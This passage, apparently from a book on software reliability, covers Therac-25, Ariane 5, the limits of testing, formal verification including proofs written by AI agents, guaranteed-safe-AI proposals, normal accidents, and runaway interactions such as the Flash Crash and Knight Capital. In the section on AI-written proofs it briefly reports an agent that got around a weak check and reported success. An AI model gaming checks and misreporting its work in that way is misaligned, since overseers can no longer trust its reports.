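3. The first task should have noticed the change. Because of a programming error, it looked for changes only at the beginning of the 8 seconds.
4. Another task, which controlled the turntable, read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. No part of the software compared the beam settings with the turntable. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment.

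The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the hospital put it back into service. Four days later, it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. The machine had treated more than 500 patients in Tyler before the first accident, and the operator had become a faster typist during that time.

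The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero, and one routine tried to keep the counter above zero by adding 1 to it on every pass. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so every 256th pass reset it to zero and the software skipped the check. An integer with no upper limit would never have returned to zero. Leveson and Turner report that the operator pressed a button exactly when the counter was zero, and the full beam fired with no target in place. AECL fixed the error by setting the counter to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

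Before the accidents, AECL had tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that testing had lasted 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant hours of use, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

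The timing error also existed in the Therac-20, but it injured nobody because that machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the only symptom was blown fuses whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine. Designers can therefore remove the danger of a software error without finding the error, if the safeguard does not depend on the same software.

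### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, about 30 seconds after lift-off, then broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was a single conversion of a number in software reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch. This function was useless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it had kept running for about 40 seconds so that the crew could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

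The function converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value had always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. An identical backup unit, which ran the same software on the same data, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit sent a diagnostic message and shut down. The rocket's main computer treated the message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

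The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error, but protected only four to save computing time. They had reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal value, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

The software nevertheless met its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification, which also required the unit to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably still working, but it doesn't help when both units have the same error. The Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, whereas the project had assumed the opposite. Three years earlier, Leveson and Turner had observed that most computer-related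 accidents came from errors in the requirements and comparatively few from errors in the code.

The Ariane 5 failure was much easier to explain than to predict. The investigators recovered both units, read their memories and reproduced the whole failure in a simulation with the real trajectory. They could reproduce it because the software was deterministic and they knew its input. Hager also knew the operator's input in Tyler, but he could reproduce the accident only after he discovered that the timing of the input mattered.

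### Why testing cannot close the gap

A test with the trajectory of Ariane 5 would have revealed the error before the flight, and a test with a list of a billion items would have exposed the overflow in binary search. But testers have to choose their tests before they know where the errors are.

Even a tiny program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Meyer's example is a program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. Each number has 2³² possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 585 years. A third 32-bit input would multiply that time by more than four billion.

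Timing adds possibilities even when the inputs stay the same. Threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. A computer can interleave the steps of two 10-step threads in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 different orders. With three such threads, there are about 5.6 trillion.

A test may rarely trigger the harmful orders. Suppose two threads in a booking system each record a sale by reading the number of seats sold, adding 1 and writing the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the count misses a sale. The six steps can occur in 20 orders, and only two give the right answer, those in which one thread finishes before the other starts. But each thread needs only a tiny fraction of a second, so one usually finishes before the other starts and the test passes. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the tester normally can't control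 the order.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show that a program has errors but never that it has none. Meyer considers this a good advertisement for testing, because finding errors is valuable. But showing that a program works for every input requires a different kind of argument.

### Proof by loop invariant

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every round. A well-chosen invariant implies that the result is correct when the loop ends. Programmers prove an invariant by mathematical induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first case and that each case implies the next.

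Meyer's final version of binary search uses two positions, i and j, to mark the part of the list that may still contain the wanted item. This part begins at i and ends just before j. For a list of n items, i starts at 1 and j at n + 1. Each round checks the item at a middle position m in this part. If the item is too small, i becomes m + 1. If it is too large, j becomes m. If it is the wanted item, the search ends. The search also ends when i and j meet, and the program then reports that the item is missing.

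The invariant is that every item before position i is smaller than the wanted one, and every item from position j onwards is larger. The proof has four steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because there are no items before position 1 or after position n.
2. Every round preserves it. If the item at m is too small, then all the items before it are too small as well, because the list is sorted. Moving i to m + 1 therefore excludes only items that are too small. The same reasoning applies to j.
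3. When i and j meet, every item in the list is either before i or at j or later. By the invariant, each is smaller or larger than the wanted item, which is therefore missing.
4. The loop must end, because j − i is a whole number that shrinks in every round in which the item is not found, and it cannot fall below zero.

These few lines cover every sorted list of every length, but they assume that m lies between i and j. The average of two mathematical integers always lies between them, but the computed value, −897,483,648, does not lie between 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000. Bentley's proof was sound for ideal integers, but the program ran on 32-bit integers. Bentley had seen this gap, and Meyer quotes his remark that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", followed by the question of how to prove that no overflow occurs.

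Meyer's version also fails in one case if it uses signed 32-bit integers. The starting value n + 1 overflows on a list of 2,147,483,647 items, the longest that such integers can number. People who check proofs by hand easily miss such cases, so formal verification leaves the checking to a computer, which accepts a proof that a program meets its specification only if every step follows. If the computer's rules describe 32-bit integers, the proof must show that n + 1 fits, which makes the hidden assumption explicit. On Ariane 5, a proof that the conversion never fails would likewise have needed an explicit limit on horizontal speed, which someone could have compared with the trajectory.

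### What verified software has achieved and cost

Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can verify programs that they have designed to be verified. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the central part that controls memory and other programs. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does exactly what its specification states. So the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware hold.

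The proof covered 7,500 of the original kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, but designing and writing the kernel took only about two.

The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed, many of them simple typing mistakes. Student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had uncovered 16 others before the last stage of the proof began in earnest. But later changes took a lot of work. One new feature that affected less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of additional proof, because it violated assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

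The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code deviating from its specification. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and in its assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change. Some of these test the specification itself, because the kernel might match the specification exactly without doing what its users need.

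A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so an error in it can make a program misbehave even when the source code is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct meaning, so different outputs meant that at least one compiler had made an error. In three years they reported more than 325 errors, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger.

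One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing it and found no errors in its verified central part, although they had found errors in that part of every other compiler. They found six errors in a part that the proof did not cover. They also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor omitted a 16-bit limit, so the compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit. This resembles the Ariane 5 error, except that the next program in the chain rejected the faulty instruction.

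Both projects show that proof works in practice and can remove errors that extensive testing misses. The remaining errors were in code without proofs and in the hardware descriptions that the proofs relied on.

### Proofs written by AI

Few programs have such proofs, mainly because writing them takes a lot of expert work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes this manual labour as a greater obstacle than any limit of the theory. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent may make many mistakes, but the proof checker rejects every invalid proof.

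*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) compares two proofs for parts of the same compiler. Human experts took several months to write the first, and a language model wrote the second in about 96 hours, with people only guiding and reviewing its work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they had to invent the proof strategy, while the model could follow a known one. The model's proof was longer, at 7,783 lines against 5,294, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent supervising it.

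By late 2026, agents were verifying whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in a proof of 1.6 million lines. That is eight times the length of seL4's original proof, and too long for a person to reasonably read in full. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine for running JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, that agents wrote and verified under one researcher's guidance. The first version, including its proof, took about ten working days. The goal of the proof was memory safety, meaning that the engine never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. This is narrower than proving that it runs every JavaScript program correctly.

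Estimates of the savings vary widely. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), in which agents wrote and verified security software, estimates that they cut costs by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that a model turned a mathematician's proof into 1,938 machine-checked lines for $139. At that rate, a proof as long as seL4's would cost about $14,000. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates $0.9 million to $1.8 million for seL4, based on an average of $12.60 for each of its 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals. The seL4-specific parts of the original proof took 11 person-years, or $1.65 million at an assumed $150,000 a year, so the saving would not be large. The estimates differ partly because some proofs are harder than others. The projects that agents have completed are better evidence than either calculation for seL4, and they show that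 one person with agents can now attempt work that used to need a team of specialists.

Proofs have changed what people spend time reviewing. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), an agent wrote compiler improvements together with proofs, and the developers added the improvements without looking at the code. Reviewers in the *Just Type It in Isabelle!* project did not need to check the proofs, and concentrated on whether the definitions and theorems had the meaning intended in the original paper.

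No proof checker can determine whether a specification captures what its developers intended. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that swapped two fields in the procedure for deriving encryption keys. The program passed every proof requirement and completed the opening exchange of a connection, but when the developers connected it to OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, the first encrypted message failed. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because a mistake in it can now pass through a whole system without anyone reading the code.

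### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. If certainty can't be achieved, the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

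A filter that caps the trip agent's total payments at 400 euros could have a modest guarantee of this kind. The world model would consist of a payment card and a list of purchases, and engineers would need to verify only the filter. AI agents could probably write the proof at little cost.

The main objection to more ambitious guarantees is that they need a formal model of the world and a formal definition of harm. A proof holds only in its model, so it guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. Even the payment limit depends on facts outside the program. If the bank adds a foreign-currency fee after the purchase, the traveller may pay 410 euros even though the proof is valid.

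The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. Processors have published manuals, yet seL4's assumptions about the hardware and CompCert's description of a processor still contained mistakes. Rocket engineers can calculate a trajectory well, and those on Ariane 5 had the right data but left it out of the specification. In such fields, engineers can improve their models mostly by spending more money and taking more care. An agent that can send e-mails, write programs and hire people affects much more of the world, and nobody has a mathematical model of how all the people it deals with will respond.

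Defining harm is also difficult. For the Therac-25, engineers could have specified that the strong beam must never fire unless the turntable is in the right position, and a proof or a mechanical interlock could have enforced this. That rule would have prevented the overdoses in Tyler, but it would not have protected a patient whose doctor had prescribed the wrong dose, because radiation damages tissue even when the treatment succeeds. A specification that ruled out that harm would have to state the right dose for each patient, which is a medical judgement.

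## How difficulty grows with size and interaction (1968 onward)

The seL4 kernel, which took about 25 person-years to build and verify, had only 8,700 lines of C. OS/360, an operating system that IBM wrote in the 1960s, already had about 398,500 statements in 1,043 separately written modules by early 1966. The head of IBM said that it cost more than 50 million dollars a year during its preparation and took at least 5,000 person-years of work.

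These figures appear in *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report on a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany. In October 1968, more than fifty specialists from eleven countries met there to discuss why large programs came late, cost too much and failed. The organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation, because it implied that programmers still lacked the theory and discipline of older branches of engineering.

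### The problems of scale

One participant, Edward David, reported that planners usually underestimated the work for software with new concepts by a factor of 2.5 to 4. For software that resembled earlier projects, many estimates were accurate to within 10–30%. Size alone therefore did not explain the trouble, and novelty was part of the cause. David used "scale" to cover lines of code, the number of different situations a program must fit, the number of hardware configurations it must run on, and the range of faulty inputs it must handle.

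Another participant estimated that testing a change to a large online system cost almost 100 times as much as making it. The computer scientist Alan Perlis drew laughter when he answered "Seven" to a question about how many errors people should accept in a system of a million instructions.

Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the "software crisis" to promote their remedies. Randell himself later judged, in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, that packaged software, which hardly existed in 1968, had been very successful, but that some large systems built for a single customer still had the old problems.

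Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, gave the best-known explanation of why size matters. His *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem. A railway's booking system has to deal with refunds, child fares and cancelled trains, whatever language its programmers use. Accidental difficulties come from how the software is produced, such as having to write it in machine instructions. Better programming languages had removed many accidental difficulties and made programmers at least five times as productive. Removing all the remaining accidental work would only double productivity if that work took up half of the effort, and could increase it tenfold only if it took up more than nine-tenths.

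Brooks thought that a program's essential complexity grows faster than its size. When programmers notice two similar parts, they combine them into one, so a longer program has more distinct parts that can affect each other, whereas a taller building mostly repeats the same floor.

Brooks predicted in 1986 that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. AI agents have since exceeded tenfold in some projects, such as the verified security software whose developers estimated savings of 20 to 40 times. People still had to decide what that software should do, and Brooks considered specification and design the hard part of building software.

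### Counting the combinations

Suppose the booking system has 30 options that can each be on or off, such as seat reservations, loyalty points and payment in foreign currency. Each option can pair with 29 others, but multiplying 30 by 29 counts every pair twice, so there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. There are 2³⁰ complete configurations, because each option doubles the number.

| Options | Pairs | Configurations | Time to test all, at one per second |
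|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35,000 years |

Many faults involve only one or two options, and testers can cover all of those with eight runs. In the first run, they turn every option off. In the other seven, they turn each option on exactly four times, using a different set of four runs for each option. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 30 options. Any two sets overlap, so at least one run has both options on. The sets are the same size but not identical, so each option is also on without the other in at least one run. The first run has both off, so every pair occurs in all four possible settings.

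A fault that needs a particular setting of all 30 options occurs in one configuration in a billion, so eight runs will almost certainly miss it. The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on how many parts must combine to cause a failure, which testers usually don't know.

### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on this software but resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he explained why he thought nobody could ever trust the software.

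His general argument is that programs lack continuity, so a small change in input can have a large effect. If a steel beam holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes, an engineer can expect it to hold 11, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the beam. But passing a test on one input is little evidence that a program will work on nearby ones. The counter in the Therac-25 radiation machine worked at 254 and 255, but the next step reset it to zero and switched off a safety check.

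Earlier digital devices had so few states that engineers tested every one. Computer circuits have far more states, but they consist largely of copies of small units that engineers can test exhaustively. Software also has a huge number of states, but it lacks this repetition.

However, a program often handles a whole range of inputs with the same instructions, so testers concentrate on the edges of these ranges, such as 255 and 256. This works well when they know where the edges are.

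Parnas also objected that the programmers of a missile defence system would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. The battle would also be too short for programmers to correct errors during it, as they normally did to make military software reliable. Parnas recalled that helicopters took programmers to Navy ships, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam.

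Some of these obstacles turned out to be temporary. Parnas wrote that mathematical logic was far from able to handle even small software systems, but engineers have since verified whole operating systems. A proof about missile defence would still need a formal description of the enemy's weapons.

### How long a test would have to run

Even if nobody can test every input, engineers might still measure how often a program fails. A deterministic program can have a meaningful failure rate because its inputs vary in use, which makes its failures irregular. For life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, the required probability of failure has typically been between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours.

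In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to demonstrate such low failure rates. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour averages one failure every billion hours, or about 114,000 years. At a limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the average time between failures is ten times as long.

A test with no failures would have to last even longer to be convincing. If a program's failure rate is λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would therefore need about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. After one year without a failure, they could say with the same confidence only that the program fails less than once every four months or so on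 average.

Running many copies of the software at once shortens the wait. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would accumulate a billion hours in about 11 years. A fleet in service can therefore supply the evidence eventually, but only after passengers have flown with the software and if nobody changes it in the meantime.

One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli considered is to extrapolate from the improvement engineers see as they remove errors. In data from one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as engineers removed six errors. The fitted trend implied that each removal cut the probability to about a quarter. If this continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission with ten inputs a second. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because such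 rare errors hardly ever cause failures.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can misunderstand the same difficult case. Several versions may still be safer than one, but engineers can't calculate how much safer by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

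These results apply most strongly to systems that must handle many inputs every second. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run it ten times a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. A formal proof avoids the statistical problem, but confidence then depends on the proof's assumptions.

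### Normal accidents and their critics

Large systems also fail in ways that involve machines, operators and organisations together. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, names two properties that make a system prone to them:

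- **Interactive complexity** means that small failures can combine in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate.
- **Tight coupling** means that processes follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can replace an absent one and the dean can postpone a bad decision. Perrow considered nuclear power plants both complex and tightly coupled. He called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

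At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled each one separately, but together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer saw what was wrong, but by then more than half of the core had melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems of this kind if an accident could kill hundreds of people.

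Other researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best cases as "nearly error free". The researchers attributed this record to training, constant attention to small problems, backup staff and equipment, and the authority of front-line workers to act in a crisis. If they are right, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow regarded as inevitable.

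*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both sides. Perrow's ratings of whole industries fit the accident record badly. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as less risky, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents occurred, which would make the argument circular.

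The rival researchers had chosen organisations for their good records, so they could not show that the practices they observed had caused those records. These organisations also used stable, well-understood technology, and the researchers visited the aircraft carriers among them in peacetime, when a captain could delay a landing.

Leveson and colleagues argue that coupling is mostly a choice. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers accept tighter coupling because it is often more efficient. Designers can therefore avoid accidents that Perrow considered inevitable by accepting less efficiency, at least in systems whose purpose allows some slack.

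Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. In 1999 the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the software interpreted them as contact with the ground, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early. Every part worked as specified, so neither a backup nor a separate test of each part would have prevented the crash.

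Their point about stopping matters for any automated system, because stopping is safe only if the designers have kept a safe state available. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, which is sensible because the aircraft can almost always fly another circuit through nearly empty sky. At a busy airport, however, pilots who aborted a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

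### Whether faults multiply as programs grow

Brooks and Perrow reasoned mostly from examples. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) instead analysed more than 5,000 recorded faults from two releases of a commercial telephone switching system, with 140 and 246 modules. A small number of modules contained most of the faults. But they found no evidence that larger modules had more faults per line, or that popular measures of complexity identified faulty modules well.

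Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of another telephone system. They confirmed that faults cluster and that size is not a useful predictor. Faults per line were of the same order of magnitude in the five releases and the earlier studies.

If the number of faults per line stays roughly constant, a program ten times as long has about ten times as many faults. Other studies have found a different pattern in small modules. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) cites one in which, among modules of up to 500 lines, longer modules had fewer faults per line. This could be because every module brings some faults regardless of its length, such as wrong assumptions about other modules, so dividing a program too finely adds faults.

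However, fault counts are a weak guide to how a program will behave. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that, in the system Fenton and Ohlsson studied, nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. Both replications of the study found the opposite: the same modules tended to be faulty before and after release. Earlier research had found that a small proportion of faults causes most failures, so two programs with the same number of faults can differ greatly in how often they fail.

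The constant rate may also be due to engineers working harder on the difficult modules. The original study and its first replication had no data on how much testing each module received. The counts therefore don't refute Brooks, whose claim was about the difficulty of the work, but they do contradict the simpler idea that errors inevitably become more frequent as programs grow.

Flight software can be made very reliable with a great deal of effort. It controls much of a modern airliner, and airliners have few accidents. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) describes how reliability predictions and risk criteria helped engineers decide when they had tested the Space Shuttle's flight software enough. Parnas mentions one failure, in which an unlucky sequence of events between the Shuttle's computers prevented a launch. It did no harm because the Shuttle was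 still on the ground.

This record depends on pilots, backup systems and slow, careful changes as well as on code. Aircraft can crash when designers misjudge how these work together. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a control program repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false sensor readings, killing 346 people.

### What modules buy

Modular design can reduce the number of test runs. If the booking system's 30 options belong to three modules of 10 each, and the modules do not affect each other, testers need 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 runs instead of more than a billion. At one run per second, this takes 51 minutes instead of 34 years.

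Modules have to exchange some information to be useful. If each module also receives one on/off signal from another, its number of cases doubles and testers need 6,144 runs, still far fewer than a billion. If each module can react to all 20 options in the other two, the total returns to a billion configurations. The reduction in testing therefore depends on how little information the modules exchange.

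It also depends on whether the engineers have described everything that passes between the components. The designers of the Mars Polar Lander overlooked one of these connections. Parnas, who favoured modules, warned that surprises remain even in well-structured systems, because people can't foresee all the conditions that arise when many components interact. He also found that good structure was hard to achieve and rare in practice.

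When programs belong to different owners, nobody designs the connections between them. Two programs that each perform a single multiplication can together produce a result that neither owner wanted.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. Eisen worked out the cause by watching the prices, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

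A seller called profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who wants to be slightly cheaper. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book, and that it planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it if anyone ordered one.

One round of both rules multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. After n rounds, a price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ, so it doubles roughly every three rounds. If the product of the two factors had been below 1, the price would have shrunk towards zero.

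The formula closely reproduces the prices Eisen saw. On the first day, the lower price was $1,730,045.91, from which the formula gives a bordeebook price of about $2,198,177. After two more rounds, it gives $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day. After eight further rounds, it gives about $23,698,700, and the highest price was $23,698,655.93. The differences come from rounding the factors.

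The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.2706 times profnath's price.

Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the price to five digits, but each seller knew only one. Each rule is harmless by itself, because a seller who reacts to a fixed price changes its price once and then stops. The runaway growth came from the loop between the two rules. Either seller could have prevented it by setting a maximum price, even without understanding the loop.

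### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets contain many such loops, which run much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then regained most of the loss almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US securities and futures markets, published a joint report on the event that September.

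At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track an index of 500 large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule was based on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This repeated trading of the same contracts raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster just as real buyers were becoming scarce.

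At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many traders and automated systems had withdrawn from the stock market, leaving so few offers to buy or sell that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

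Investigators had detailed records of the trades but still needed almost five months to produce their account, and it did not settle what caused the crash. The exchange's operator disputed the importance of the fund's program. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. When many programs react to each other, people can still disagree about which ones mattered, even with a complete record of what the programs did.

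### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, lost more than $460 million because of an interaction between old and new code in its own system. The SEC set out the causes in an order of October 2013:

1. Knight's software for sending out orders still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. It divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until the customer's order was complete.
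2. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted completed shares. Power Peg could no longer detect that an order was complete, but nobody tested it again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed a new function in place of Power Peg and reused the old on/off signal to activate it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, which began to send orders without end.

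In 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, it had sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff did not act on them.

Engineers trying to fix the problem suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The signal then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no automatic check that compared outgoing orders with the orders customers had placed. Such a check could have stopped the trading even if no one understood the cause.

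None of these programs learned anything or was intelligent in any ordinary sense. Companies are now considering having AI agents make such repairs. The agents would have to diagnose faults like Knight's under the same time pressure. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects them to succeed in many cases, but fears an incident where their failed repairs add to the original fault and people have to sort out both while the agents are still acting.

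## The argument over tools and agents (2012 onward)

Knight's programs followed rules that did not change as they ran. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in *Science* that machines able to improve their own methods of reaching a goal could behave in ways their programmers had not foreseen. In September the computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

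### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's main example was a program that learns to play checkers (draughts), of a type Samuel himself had written at IBM. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. It plays the highest-scoring move, and from time to time it reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones that were won. Samuel reported that after 8 to 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. He had supplied the rules and an incomplete list of quantities to score, but he did not know what their weights should be.

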